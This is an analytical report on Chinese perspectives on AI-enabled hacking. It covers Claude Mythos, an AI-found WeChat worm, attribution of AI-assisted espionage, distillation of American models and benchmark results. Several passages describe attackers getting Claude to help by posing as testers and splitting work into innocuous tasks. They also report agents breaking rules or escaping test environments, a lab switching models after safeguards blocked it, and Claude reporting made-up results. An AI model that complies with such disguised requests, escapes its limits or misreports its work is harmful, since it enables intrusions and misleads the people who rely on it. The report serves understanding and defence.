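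The reply is stronger on cyber defence. Chinese defenders had no early access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, while the group in Anthropic's report used Claude despite the access ban. A ban helps only if it hinders attackers more than defenders, and attackers are more willing to use false accounts. But official access for Chinese companies would make it easier for hackers to hide among legitimate customers.

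Mandatory tracking could have a similar drawback for Washington. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the argument that foreign governments would distrust tracked chips and move away from American technology, which would reduce the dependence that Lutnick wanted to preserve. In March 2026, the American chip industry's main association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a House committee still advanced the Chip Security Act that month. In November, the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a valid operating licence before they could connect.

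## AI that finds and exploits software flaws

Claude Mythos has probably worried Chinese security experts more than any other American technology that China can't easily get. Anthropic announced a preview of the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, Anthropic said that some of these abilities came from general improvements in the model, not from deliberate training. If so, other developers may produce similar abilities just by building better general models.

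### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker first has to find a flaw, for example a place where a program copies incoming data without checking that it fits into the memory reserved for it. Many such flaws only make the program crash. To turn one into an exploit, the attacker has to work out which data will overwrite the right part of memory and make the program run the attacker's commands. One exploit often gives only limited access, so attackers chain several together. The first might take over a messaging app, the second the whole phone, and the third the office network that the phone connects to.

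Finding and exploiting software flaws used to take skilled people weeks or months, because they had to read code, guess, test and start again. A language model can do much of this faster and try many ideas at once. In a case Google recorded in September 2026, intruders went from breaking into cloud systems to stealing login details on a large scale in under six hours, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

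Defenders have to learn of the flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Anyone who installs the patch late may be in more danger than before its release. Ifeng expects AI to shorten the time defenders have from weeks to days or even hours.

### The WeChat worm

On 8 September 2026 the small Californian security company Calif demonstrated a worm, a program that spreads by itself, for WeChat. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a memory flaw in the app's voice-call code. The attacker calls a phone and takes over its WeChat account within seconds, while it is still ringing, so nobody has to answer. The hijacked account can then call the victim's friends and take over their accounts. The caller must be on the victim's friend list, but an attacker can get around this by compromising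 one of the friends first. WeChat and its mainland version have about 1.44 billion monthly users.

| 2026 | Calif | Tencent, WeChat's owner |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | Engineers learn of the flaw that their AI found, and report it | – |
| 25–29 July | – | Blocks Calif's accounts, then restores them |
| 30 July | First working exploit, on Android | – |
| 11 August | Finished worm for Android phones and iPhones | – |
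| 21 August | – | Publishes new versions of the app that stop the attack |
| 28 August | Confirms that the attack no longer works on any account | – |
| 4 September | – | Confirms that attackers could have used the flaw to run commands remotely |

Calif says it took about two days to find the flaw and write the first exploit, and another week to build the worm. These are presumably working days, since 19 days passed between the engineers' first look and the finished worm. Even at that pace, an attacker would have had the worm ten days before the first fix and 17 days before Calif could confirm that every account was safe. Tencent had known about the flaw since 24 July because Calif reported it, which a real attacker would not have done.

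Ifeng reports that Tencent found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Tencent made the final fix on its own servers, so users didn't need to do anything. Calif, which sells security services, has held back the technical details for a conference, but it says Tencent has accepted that the flaw was serious. Calif also says AI can already do most of the work on such a worm, while its own staff chose the target and decided how to test it safely. The case is good evidence that a few experts can now do the work of a large team, but weaker evidence for Calif's further claim that less skilled people can do the same.

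### The three cyber risks in Framework 3.0

The framework lists the spread of attack skills first among its cyber risks. TC260 warns that people can now launch complex attacks by giving orders in ordinary language, and may even build autonomous cyberweapons and pass them on. There is some evidence that the number of capable attackers is growing. Martin reports that the Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find zero-days included two people whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates. But students can be very good programmers, so this doesn't show that a beginner could have done it.

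TC260's second concern is that defence will lag behind attack. Traditional security software recognises an attack by fixed rules or by its resemblance to earlier malware. If an AI system rewrites its malware for every target and changes tactics when blocked, such software may not recognise the attack. TC260 calls this a risk of "structural failure", and adds that the uneven development of AI will upset the balance of cyber capabilities. It doesn't say whose capabilities it means, but Chinese complaints about Mythos are mostly about a gap between countries.

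Some people in the industry go further. In June 2026 the news site The Paper reported that practitioners thought finding a flaw and then patching it would no longer work. They also expected strong growth in demand for security products, so they stood to gain from this conclusion. The WeChat case doesn't support their view, because finding and patching still worked, though it would have been too slow against a determined attacker.

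The third risk is that an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules to complete it, decides on its own to attack and breaks into a computer system. TC260 says weak limits on the model's behaviour, poor isolation and inadequate monitoring could let faulty reasoning lead directly to real operations. It cites escapes from test environments and simulated multi-step attacks that advanced models carried out by themselves. Western developers and evaluators have disclosed such cases, so the behaviour is well documented. However, some of them happened during hacking tests, where the model already had an offensive task and suitable tools. An agent that books meetings is much less likely to start an attack. TC260's worst case, a large-scale incident without warning, hasn't happened in the tests it describes.

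### Chinese reactions to Mythos

Some of the early scepticism about Mythos came from the West. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the announcement a "PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. ChinaTalk found few observers in China who loudly doubted the model's abilities, although Anthropic's chief executive is known there for his hard line on the country. Chinese commentators were more suspicious of the company's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic selling protection from cyberattacks and ranking its customers by how much they paid and how well their values matched its own.

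A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an joked that, if Anthropic's technical report was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river, but said the published flaws were not yet the kind that would let someone empty users' Alipay accounts. Wen'an thought the main change was that attacks would need less expertise, and considered it sensible to let large companies check their own systems first.

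By the end of April, Chinese security experts were beginning to warn publicly about attacks using such models, according to The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026), a digest of a South China Morning Post report. One worry was that the isolated networks and surveillance China relies on may not catch an attack that a model has designed.

The strongest complaint was about exclusion from Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws before hackers did. The first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but no Chinese company. ChinaTalk quotes China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, who point out that Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the same open-source software and many of the same operating systems.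 Glasswing members learn of the flaws and repair them early, while Chinese companies have to search for them on their own and stay exposed for longer.

Once an open-source project publishes a patch, a bank in Shanghai can install it on the same day as one in New York, so the analysts exaggerate when they say that Chinese vendors can't get the fixes. The members' advantage is that they know about a flaw before the patch is published, while others don't. The analysts' concern is stronger for Chinese software that no member uses, because members have little reason to check it.

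At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its AI model Mythos, and the company refused. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese officials privately feared someone could turn the model into an offensive weapon.

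They had some reason for this. In June the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) deploy Mythos for offensive operations. A person close to the matter said Mythos would be useful against networks in countries such as China or Iran. Guo and Li (2026) wrote in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, that it was unclear whether the engineers assisted in any active operation.

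### The search for a Chinese Mythos

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. He said it had made finding flaws a hundred times faster. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports his main argument, that American organisations can use the model to scan Chinese systems while China can't even look at it. Zhou wanted a domestic equivalent that would give China a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", as nuclear weapons do.

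The comparison is weak because a country can display a missile without losing it, but a secret flaw becomes useless once the other side learns of it and patches it. A country could still threaten to find new flaws faster than its opponent can repair them, though it would struggle to prove that it can without revealing some of them.

Zhou also had a commercial interest, since 360 used the same conference to launch Tulongfeng (图龙锋), a system that searches for flaws automatically. He said that it matched Mythos at finding flaws and surpassed it in some respects, according to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026). He acknowledged that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. To compensate, 360 uses a group of cooperating agents. They identify the most exposed parts of a program, follow data through its files, and write an exploit in a closed environment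 to check that a suspected flaw is real.

By the launch, Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, and regulators had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%, as high-risk. The rest may be minor or still under review, so the total is weak evidence of how the system compares with Mythos. Three flaws in Microsoft products, which Zhou said Microsoft had acknowledged, are better evidence. They had gone unnoticed for five years in Windows, eight in Office and ten in Excel. A fair comparison would require both systems to search the same software under the same conditions, but 360 has no official access to Mythos.

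360 upgraded Tulongfeng at the end of July, after the American disclosures about agents in hacking tests. The headline of 环球网's *360升级“中国版Mythos”图龙锋，应对AI攻防新风险* (2026) calls it the "Chinese version of Mythos". According to a Taiwanese technology site, the Wall Street Journal had reported in June that a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, matched Mythos on some security tasks.

### What Chen Yixin wrote about the two models

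In *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, Stan (2026) paraphrases the key sentence of Chen's September essay. By Stan's account, Chen writes that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a point at which AI makes finding flaws and developing malware markedly more efficient and easier to weaponize, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

He described a new phase of "vulnerability industrialization" (Martin's translation) in which AI fights AI. He wrote that some countries and organisations can already find many flaws quickly, link them into attack paths and complete complex hacking tasks automatically.

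Chen did not say that anyone had used either model against China, and he gave no example of an attack. His claims about what the models can do are fairly well supported. Mythos had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video and audio. GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security researchers and defenders, scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test, more than Mythos, according to 快科技's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026). Chen treats a tool designed for defence as a threat, which is reasonable because defenders and attackers start by looking for the same flaws. But these abilities alone do not show that Chinese power plants or banks are now easier to break into, which also depends on how well they maintain their software and who has access to the models.

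Chen also left out China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies. His warning would apply to them too, since a Chinese agency with a similar model could search foreign infrastructure in the same way.

Attention to hacking has changed the wider Chinese debate on AI risk. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the news agency AFP that jumps in AI's abilities and incidents that served as "warning shots" had pushed AI up the government's list of priorities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. He added that Beijing still sees AI as being like electricity or the car, very useful and ultimately manageable through regulation.

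### The Five Eyes warning and the evidence since

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had reached a similar view three months before Chen. In June 2026 they warned that the most advanced models would transform both attack and defence within months. Newsweek's *Why the AI Nightmare Is a Dream Come True* (2026) connects the warning with Mythos, which could reportedly penetrate some of the NSA's most secure networks in certain contexts. The Five Eyes also included the benefits for defenders, while Chen's passage emphasises attacks.

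By mid-September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but Martin notes that nobody had observed a proportionate increase in cyberattacks. This supports the claim that flaws are now easier to find, but not the claim that a wave of AI-driven attacks had already begun.

The difference has several possible explanations. Defenders report the flaws they find, so a record number of reports may partly mean that the defence is working. Many criminals don't need new flaws because they can still get in with stolen passwords or through old, unpatched flaws. A spy who breaks in with a zero-day will try to stay hidden, and victims may not notice for months. The quiet summer is therefore better evidence against immediate mass attacks than against secret ones, and three months is a short time to judge such a forecast.

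By November, the British forecast was more specific. The National Cyber Security Centre said in its annual review that AI would probably enable a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, and called China "best placed" to launch AI-powered attacks on Britain. Guo and Li report that Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, replied that Western countries, not China, were turning advanced AI into a weapon. He said Britain wanted to deny the countries it threatened the right to build their own deterrent.

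Xiao has a point that Western institutions built and tested the most worrying models first, and the report about the NSA supports him. But China could still be developing the same abilities, and his argument for a deterrent, like Zhou's, assumes that it should. The British statement is a forecast, so it isn't evidence that China has already carried out such attacks.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

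AI may favor attackers because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix all of them and then wait for users to install the patches. This delay matters most in infrastructure. Tencent could protect every WeChat user by changing its own servers, but a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a control system, however quickly attackers can write an exploit with AI.

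Calif draws the opposite conclusion from its own worm, arguing that the flaws already exist and that AI lets defenders find and repair them quickly. It believes AI gives defenders the advantage if they pay attention, because well-meaning people outnumber criminals. Developers also have the source code and can search a program for flaws before releasing it. Ifeng reports that Microsoft's security agents found 16 previously unknown flaws in the networking and login components of Windows. A report on using Mythos to protect the Firefox browser, listed in *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, counts more security bugs in April 2026 than in the previous 15 months combined.

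Both arguments depend on who has the better model. Suppose a program contains 20 serious flaws that an attacker's AI can find. If the developer runs the same model first and repairs everything it finds, the attacker will have few flaws left to exploit, because the two searches will find mostly the same ones. If the developer's model is weaker and finds only 12, the attacker can still exploit the other eight, which the developer is least likely to discover before an attack. The same technology could therefore favour defenders in countries with early access to it, but attackers elsewhere.

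This is the most convincing part of the Chinese complaint about Glasswing, and American security experts have made a similar argument against their own government. After Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models in June, dozens of these experts signed an open letter warning that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026). The government was worried about who else might use the models. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, links the order to security flaws and to reports that a group with ties to China had gained access to an Anthropic model.

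A domestic substitute would reduce China's disadvantage, but it would also create unequal access inside the country. 360 offers its tools first to operators of critical infrastructure and to important makers of domestic technology, such as the operating system developer Kylin and the chip designer Phytium. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of fictional scenarios from July 2026, imagines Beijing doing the same with a much stronger model. Ministries and large state companies such as State Grid get it first, provincial governments and big technology companies two months later, and most other Chinese firms a few months after that. Meanwhile, the state security ministry uses the model to look for flaws in foreign systems. This order makes sense if the state companies have the most dangerous weaknesses, and one of the writers describes their cybersecurity as notoriously poor. But a county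 hospital or a small water company would have to wait, while its attackers might already have a comparable model.

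## Accusations of AI-assisted hacking and model copying

American companies and agencies accuse Chinese groups of using American models to break into computers, and Chinese AI companies of copying those models. Beijing rejects both charges and makes its own against the United States. Useful questions about each accusation are who makes it, what evidence is public, how the accused side responds, and how much of the work AI did.

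### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a few of them.

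The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. A person chose each target. In one example, Claude scanned the network, found a flaw, and wrote and tested an exploit within 1 to 4 hours. A person needed 2 to 10 minutes to read the results and approve the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person took 5 to 20 minutes to decide which data to keep.

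Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this mainly on the pace of the operation, which peaked at several requests per second. No person can type that fast, so the pace is good evidence of automation. But it is weaker evidence of how much Claude decided by itself, because ordinary scanning tools are just as fast. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic had little reason to invent these errors, which reflect badly on its own product.

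According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise (traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers). *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, explains that without these indicators, other organisations can't tell whether the same group has been in their networks. It contrasts the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage, in which American and allied agencies published detailed indicators. Others attacked Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt". According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture",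 meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Several experts doubted in 2025 that AI agents could carry out a multi-step attack with so little help, but by September 2026 advanced models had done so in tests. The complaint about attribution still stands. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" in its identification of a Chinese state-sponsored group, but the company's 13-page report doesn't explain why. A foreign ministry spokesman replied with a general denial that China supports hacking, though Anthropic had published few details he could have disputed.

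### The group in Changsha

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on the Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find zero-days. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) places the group in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. One of the two undergraduates had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing at Qi An Xin for a job in offensive operations.

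The group fed the software of network devices into an analysis tool and had Claude suggest where flaws might be. Claude then wrote exploits and tried them on the group's own copies of the products until one worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule, collecting public material about the US military and government even when the operators were away.

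Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but doesn't claim that the state sponsored it. The group targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments, but its members concentrated their hands-on intrusions "exclusively on domestic China victims". They also obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency, presumably through their automated workflows, since the hands-on intrusions were all domestic. The focus on Chinese victims fits poorly with a state operation, because a Chinese spy agency has easier ways to get data from Chinese companies. The members may have been criminals, freelancers or students hoping to impress an employer.

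The same report lists technical indicators for a Russian espionage group and a criminal ring but none for the group in Changsha, so outsiders must again rely on Anthropic's account.

### A practice range for attacks on neighbours

Leaked papers about a Chinese training platform are a different kind of evidence, because they come from the people who built it. The blog NetAskari first reported on them in *Critical strike*. According to The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*, malware had infected a developer's computer, and files from the computer ended up on an unprotected server.

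The platform, called Expedition Cloud, lets hackers practise on copies of "the real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina. The copies include electricity and transport systems. One team maps the network and another attacks it, but no one is assigned to defend it. The platform records every step, so analysts can replay an attack and compare different teams' methods.

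Independent experts told The Record that they were highly confident the files were authentic. CyberPeace, which built the platform, advertises its links with the government and the military, but the files don't name the customer, which could be the army, the police or the MSS. Neither CyberPeace nor the Chinese embassy in London answered The Record's questions.

The papers are strong evidence of preparation for attacks, but they don't document a real one. Practice ranges are common. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already described two Chinese ranges that offered training on industrial control systems, and NATO holds exercises on a range in Estonia. But a range that copies neighbours' networks and has no role for defenders is much harder to explain as defensive.

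The evidence about AI is weaker. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, thinks the aim is to automate attacks, because detailed records of successful operations would be useful for training an AI system. This is a reasonable inference from the design, but nobody has shown that China has trained such a system on the records. Cary and the source, The Record, also have interests of their own. In January 2026, Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies to stop using products from a group of firms that included SentinelOne and Recorded Future, the security company that owns The Record.

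### Copying a model through its answers

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the most valuable material for a company distilling a rival's model, because a new model trained on it can learn how to reach a result. Anthropic hides the full reasoning from customers and sends them a coded reference to it. Anthropic says Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

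On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies described fraudulent accounts, requests sent through cloud providers and relay services, and systems that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 American models. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of US$5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained this way.

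Anthropic published its own figures the same month. The daily averages follow from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
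| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The figure for Alibaba is far higher than the one Anthropic gave senators and White House officials in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic's letter gave a total of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic puts peak traffic at nearly three million exchanges a day. Both totals can be right only if traffic stayed very high for weeks after the period in the letter or if Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba, and Anthropic doesn't say which happened.

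The advisory does not independently confirm Anthropic's figures, because only the providers have complete records of the requests, and the agencies presumably relied on them. OpenAI's account is a more useful check. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation, according to testimony by Mahmood. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with separate records, so their agreement gives the accusations some support, although both would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors.

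### Chinese data sent to an American company

Anthropic also claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi but received Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

Some of this material was highly sensitive. A user who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese army had uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large state-owned company had entered internal code and working login details. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a city's police, and other requests that exposed login details for a Russian government database.

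If the claim is true, Chinese AI companies gave Chinese secrets to an American company that shares intelligence with the authorities. Chen blames such leaks on careless users of foreign AI products, but these users had chosen Chinese ones. The MSS's advice to use authorised platforms would not have protected them either. Chinese regulators could check the claim by examining the two companies' servers, and they have a strong security reason to do so.

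### Why Washington treats distillation as a security matter

Part of the American argument is economic. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that foreign companies could release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory describes the campaigns as "threatening U.S. technological leadership", as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

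The military argument is that copied abilities could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services. Just Security points to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. Distillation could also weaken the chip controls, because a company short of computing power needs less of it when it learns from a model that someone else has already trained. Anthropic made a similar argument in February, according to Fortune (2026).

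The last concern is that a copied model may keep dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model could help with biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. It also reports that Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills and, when Fable's safeguards thwarted the attempt, turned to another American developer's top model. The concern about safeguards is a better security argument than the one about cost, because a model that helps people build malware is dangerous whatever its developer's nationality. Kratsios had a more political worry, that distillation can remove the safeguards that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Chinese officials responsible for political security would recognise this concern but define neutrality differently.

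US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Breaking a provider's terms of use is mainly a matter for the two companies, although stealing credit cards and account keys is a crime. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

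The Next Web reports that the agencies advised providers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, a recommendation that supports a Chinese fear about foreign services. A Chinese company that trained on the altered answers would in effect be using poisoned data. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

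### Beijing's answers

In July 2026 Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its new Kimi K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). China's commerce ministry replied within days, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), that such accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis. It argued that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, that some are among the best in the world, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

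The timing argument is partly persuasive. Fable 5 was still new in June and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot can hardly have built the whole model from Fable's answers, though a few weeks might be enough for final fine-tuning. Anthropic's September report gives Kratsios little support on this point, since the Moonshot requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus, another Claude model. The report names only Zhipu as having targeted Fable.

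After the September advisory, the commerce ministry called distillation a "neutral technical means", accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the government's response did not address the allegations against each company or the account of how they had disguised their requests. None of the six companies replied to The Next Web.

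In its comparison with American companies, the ministry does not account for permission. Chinese developers publish their open-weight models for others to use, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude's answers. The charge of double standards is stronger for books. According to Fortune, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay US$1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their works from pirate libraries. This weakens Anthropic's moral position on copying but is irrelevant to whether Alibaba's staff used false accounts.

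### Chinese accusations against the United States

For years, Chinese agencies have accused the NSA of hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. China's computer virus emergency centre also published an analysis of attacks on the event's systems. Chinese state media reported that technicians suspected AI had written some of the attack code. AI authorship would be hard to prove from the code alone, and it would reveal little about who was responsible because programmers around the world were already using AI assistants.

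In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. According to the ministry, the intruders took data from employees' phones, then used stolen login details to enter the center's computers. The ministry described conventional espionage in which AI had no central role. CNCERT published a technical analysis that linked some of the tools to known NSA software, which gave outsiders more to examine than Anthropic's report did a month later. But some NSA tools had leaked years earlier, so the resemblance doesn't rule out another attacker. The US government doesn't usually confirm or deny NSA operations.

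In March 2026, China's foreign ministry complained about reports that the US Defense Department was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies to automate reconnaissance of China's critical infrastructure and possibly attacks on it. Beijing warned of greater cybersecurity risks and promised to take the necessary protective measures, according to the OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations*, an AI-generated summary. The OECD classed the matter as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm. The later report that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA deploy Mythos made the Chinese concern more plausible, but it didn't show that an attack had occurred.

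### From a computer to a government

To blame a government for an attack, investigators have to trace it to a computer, then to the person using it, then to that person's employer, and finally to an official who ordered or paid for the work. They can go wrong at any step. Attackers rent computers abroad and use stolen accounts, so the activity appears under the account owner's name. Even correctly identifying the person may not establish whether a government was responsible, as the case of the students in Changsha shows.

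Distillation is also hard to attribute. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Counting every request from those accounts as Alibaba's would exaggerate its share, so investigators need to look at what each request was for.

Investigators used to suspect a state when an attack required many skilled people. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of state involvement because AI lets individuals do such work. By that standard, its 2025 description of GTG-1002 as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated" is weaker evidence of a state than it seemed at the time.

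A model's provider has evidence that ordinary investigators lack. It can read the attackers' instructions, see when they work and notice personal details they accidentally reveal. But publishing these records could expose innocent people's data and help attackers avoid detection. An outside auditor could examine the records in confidence, count how often a person intervened and check the reasons for the attribution. This would be the best way to test Anthropic's estimate of 80% to 90%.

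Only someone with separate data, such as a victim or another security company, could confirm the break-in itself. The Russian case in Anthropic's September report comes closest to having such confirmation. Anthropic published indicators, its attribution agreed with public reporting on a known Russian group, and Microsoft had described the same method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi two months before the report. Foreign experts could test CNCERT's account of the time centre case in a similar way if they had the original malware and the centre's network records.

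Outsiders can also test a Chinese open-weight model for response patterns typical of Claude. A resemblance alone would be weak evidence of deliberate copying, because Claude's answers are widespread online and developers may collect them by accident. Payment records, internal messages or testimony from an employee would be more convincing. The Changsha case may be the easiest to check, since the victims of the hands-on intrusions were in China. If Anthropic named the victims to the Chinese police, investigators could look for traces of the intruders in the companies' systems.

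## What security tests of Chinese models have found

Outsiders can test open-weight models themselves, so claims about Chinese models are easier to check than accusations of hacking. Testers measure three things that are often confused in headlines. In a capability test, they give a model a hacking task and record how far it gets. In a refusal test, they ask for harmful help and count how often the model declines. In a hijacking test, they try prompt injection on an agent and check whether it obeys the injected instructions. An agent could resist every hijacking attempt and still write malware for any user who asked.

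### Chinese tests of hacking ability

Some of the most detailed Chinese results come from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In its first risk report, published in July 2025, the laboratory set two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the "red line" is dangerous enough to justify suspending its development or use. None of the models it tested had reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks.

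*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated this work with eight Chinese and five American models. It tested them on "capture the flag" exercises from CyBench, a public benchmark, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The models quickly solved easy and medium-difficulty exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They usually succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes.

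A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so the laboratory helped develop another benchmark, PACEbench, to test this. In its first version, seven leading models exploited some individual flaws but did much worse in networks of several computers. According to AI Safety in China, none got past real defences such as a web application firewall, which filters malicious requests to a website. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. Liu and colleagues have since expanded the benchmark to 32 environments, but their evaluation ended on 31 January 2026, before the models that most worried Western testers came out. Zhou Bowen, a co-author, chairs TC260's working group on AI, so the results should reach the people who write China's standards.

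Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that tests leading models under uniform conditions. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a risk assessment for the Center for a New American Security, relied partly on the platform's CyBench scores. Remler found that DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could handle routine security tests but needed a person's guidance for complex exploits, and he expected that Chinese models might substantially speed up an attacker's work sometime in 2026. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed one of its key thresholds.

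### The newest scores

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models since 2025. That September, it reported that the best American model solved over 20% more hacking and programming tasks than DeepSeek's best model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a much stronger model, which Z.ai released that June.

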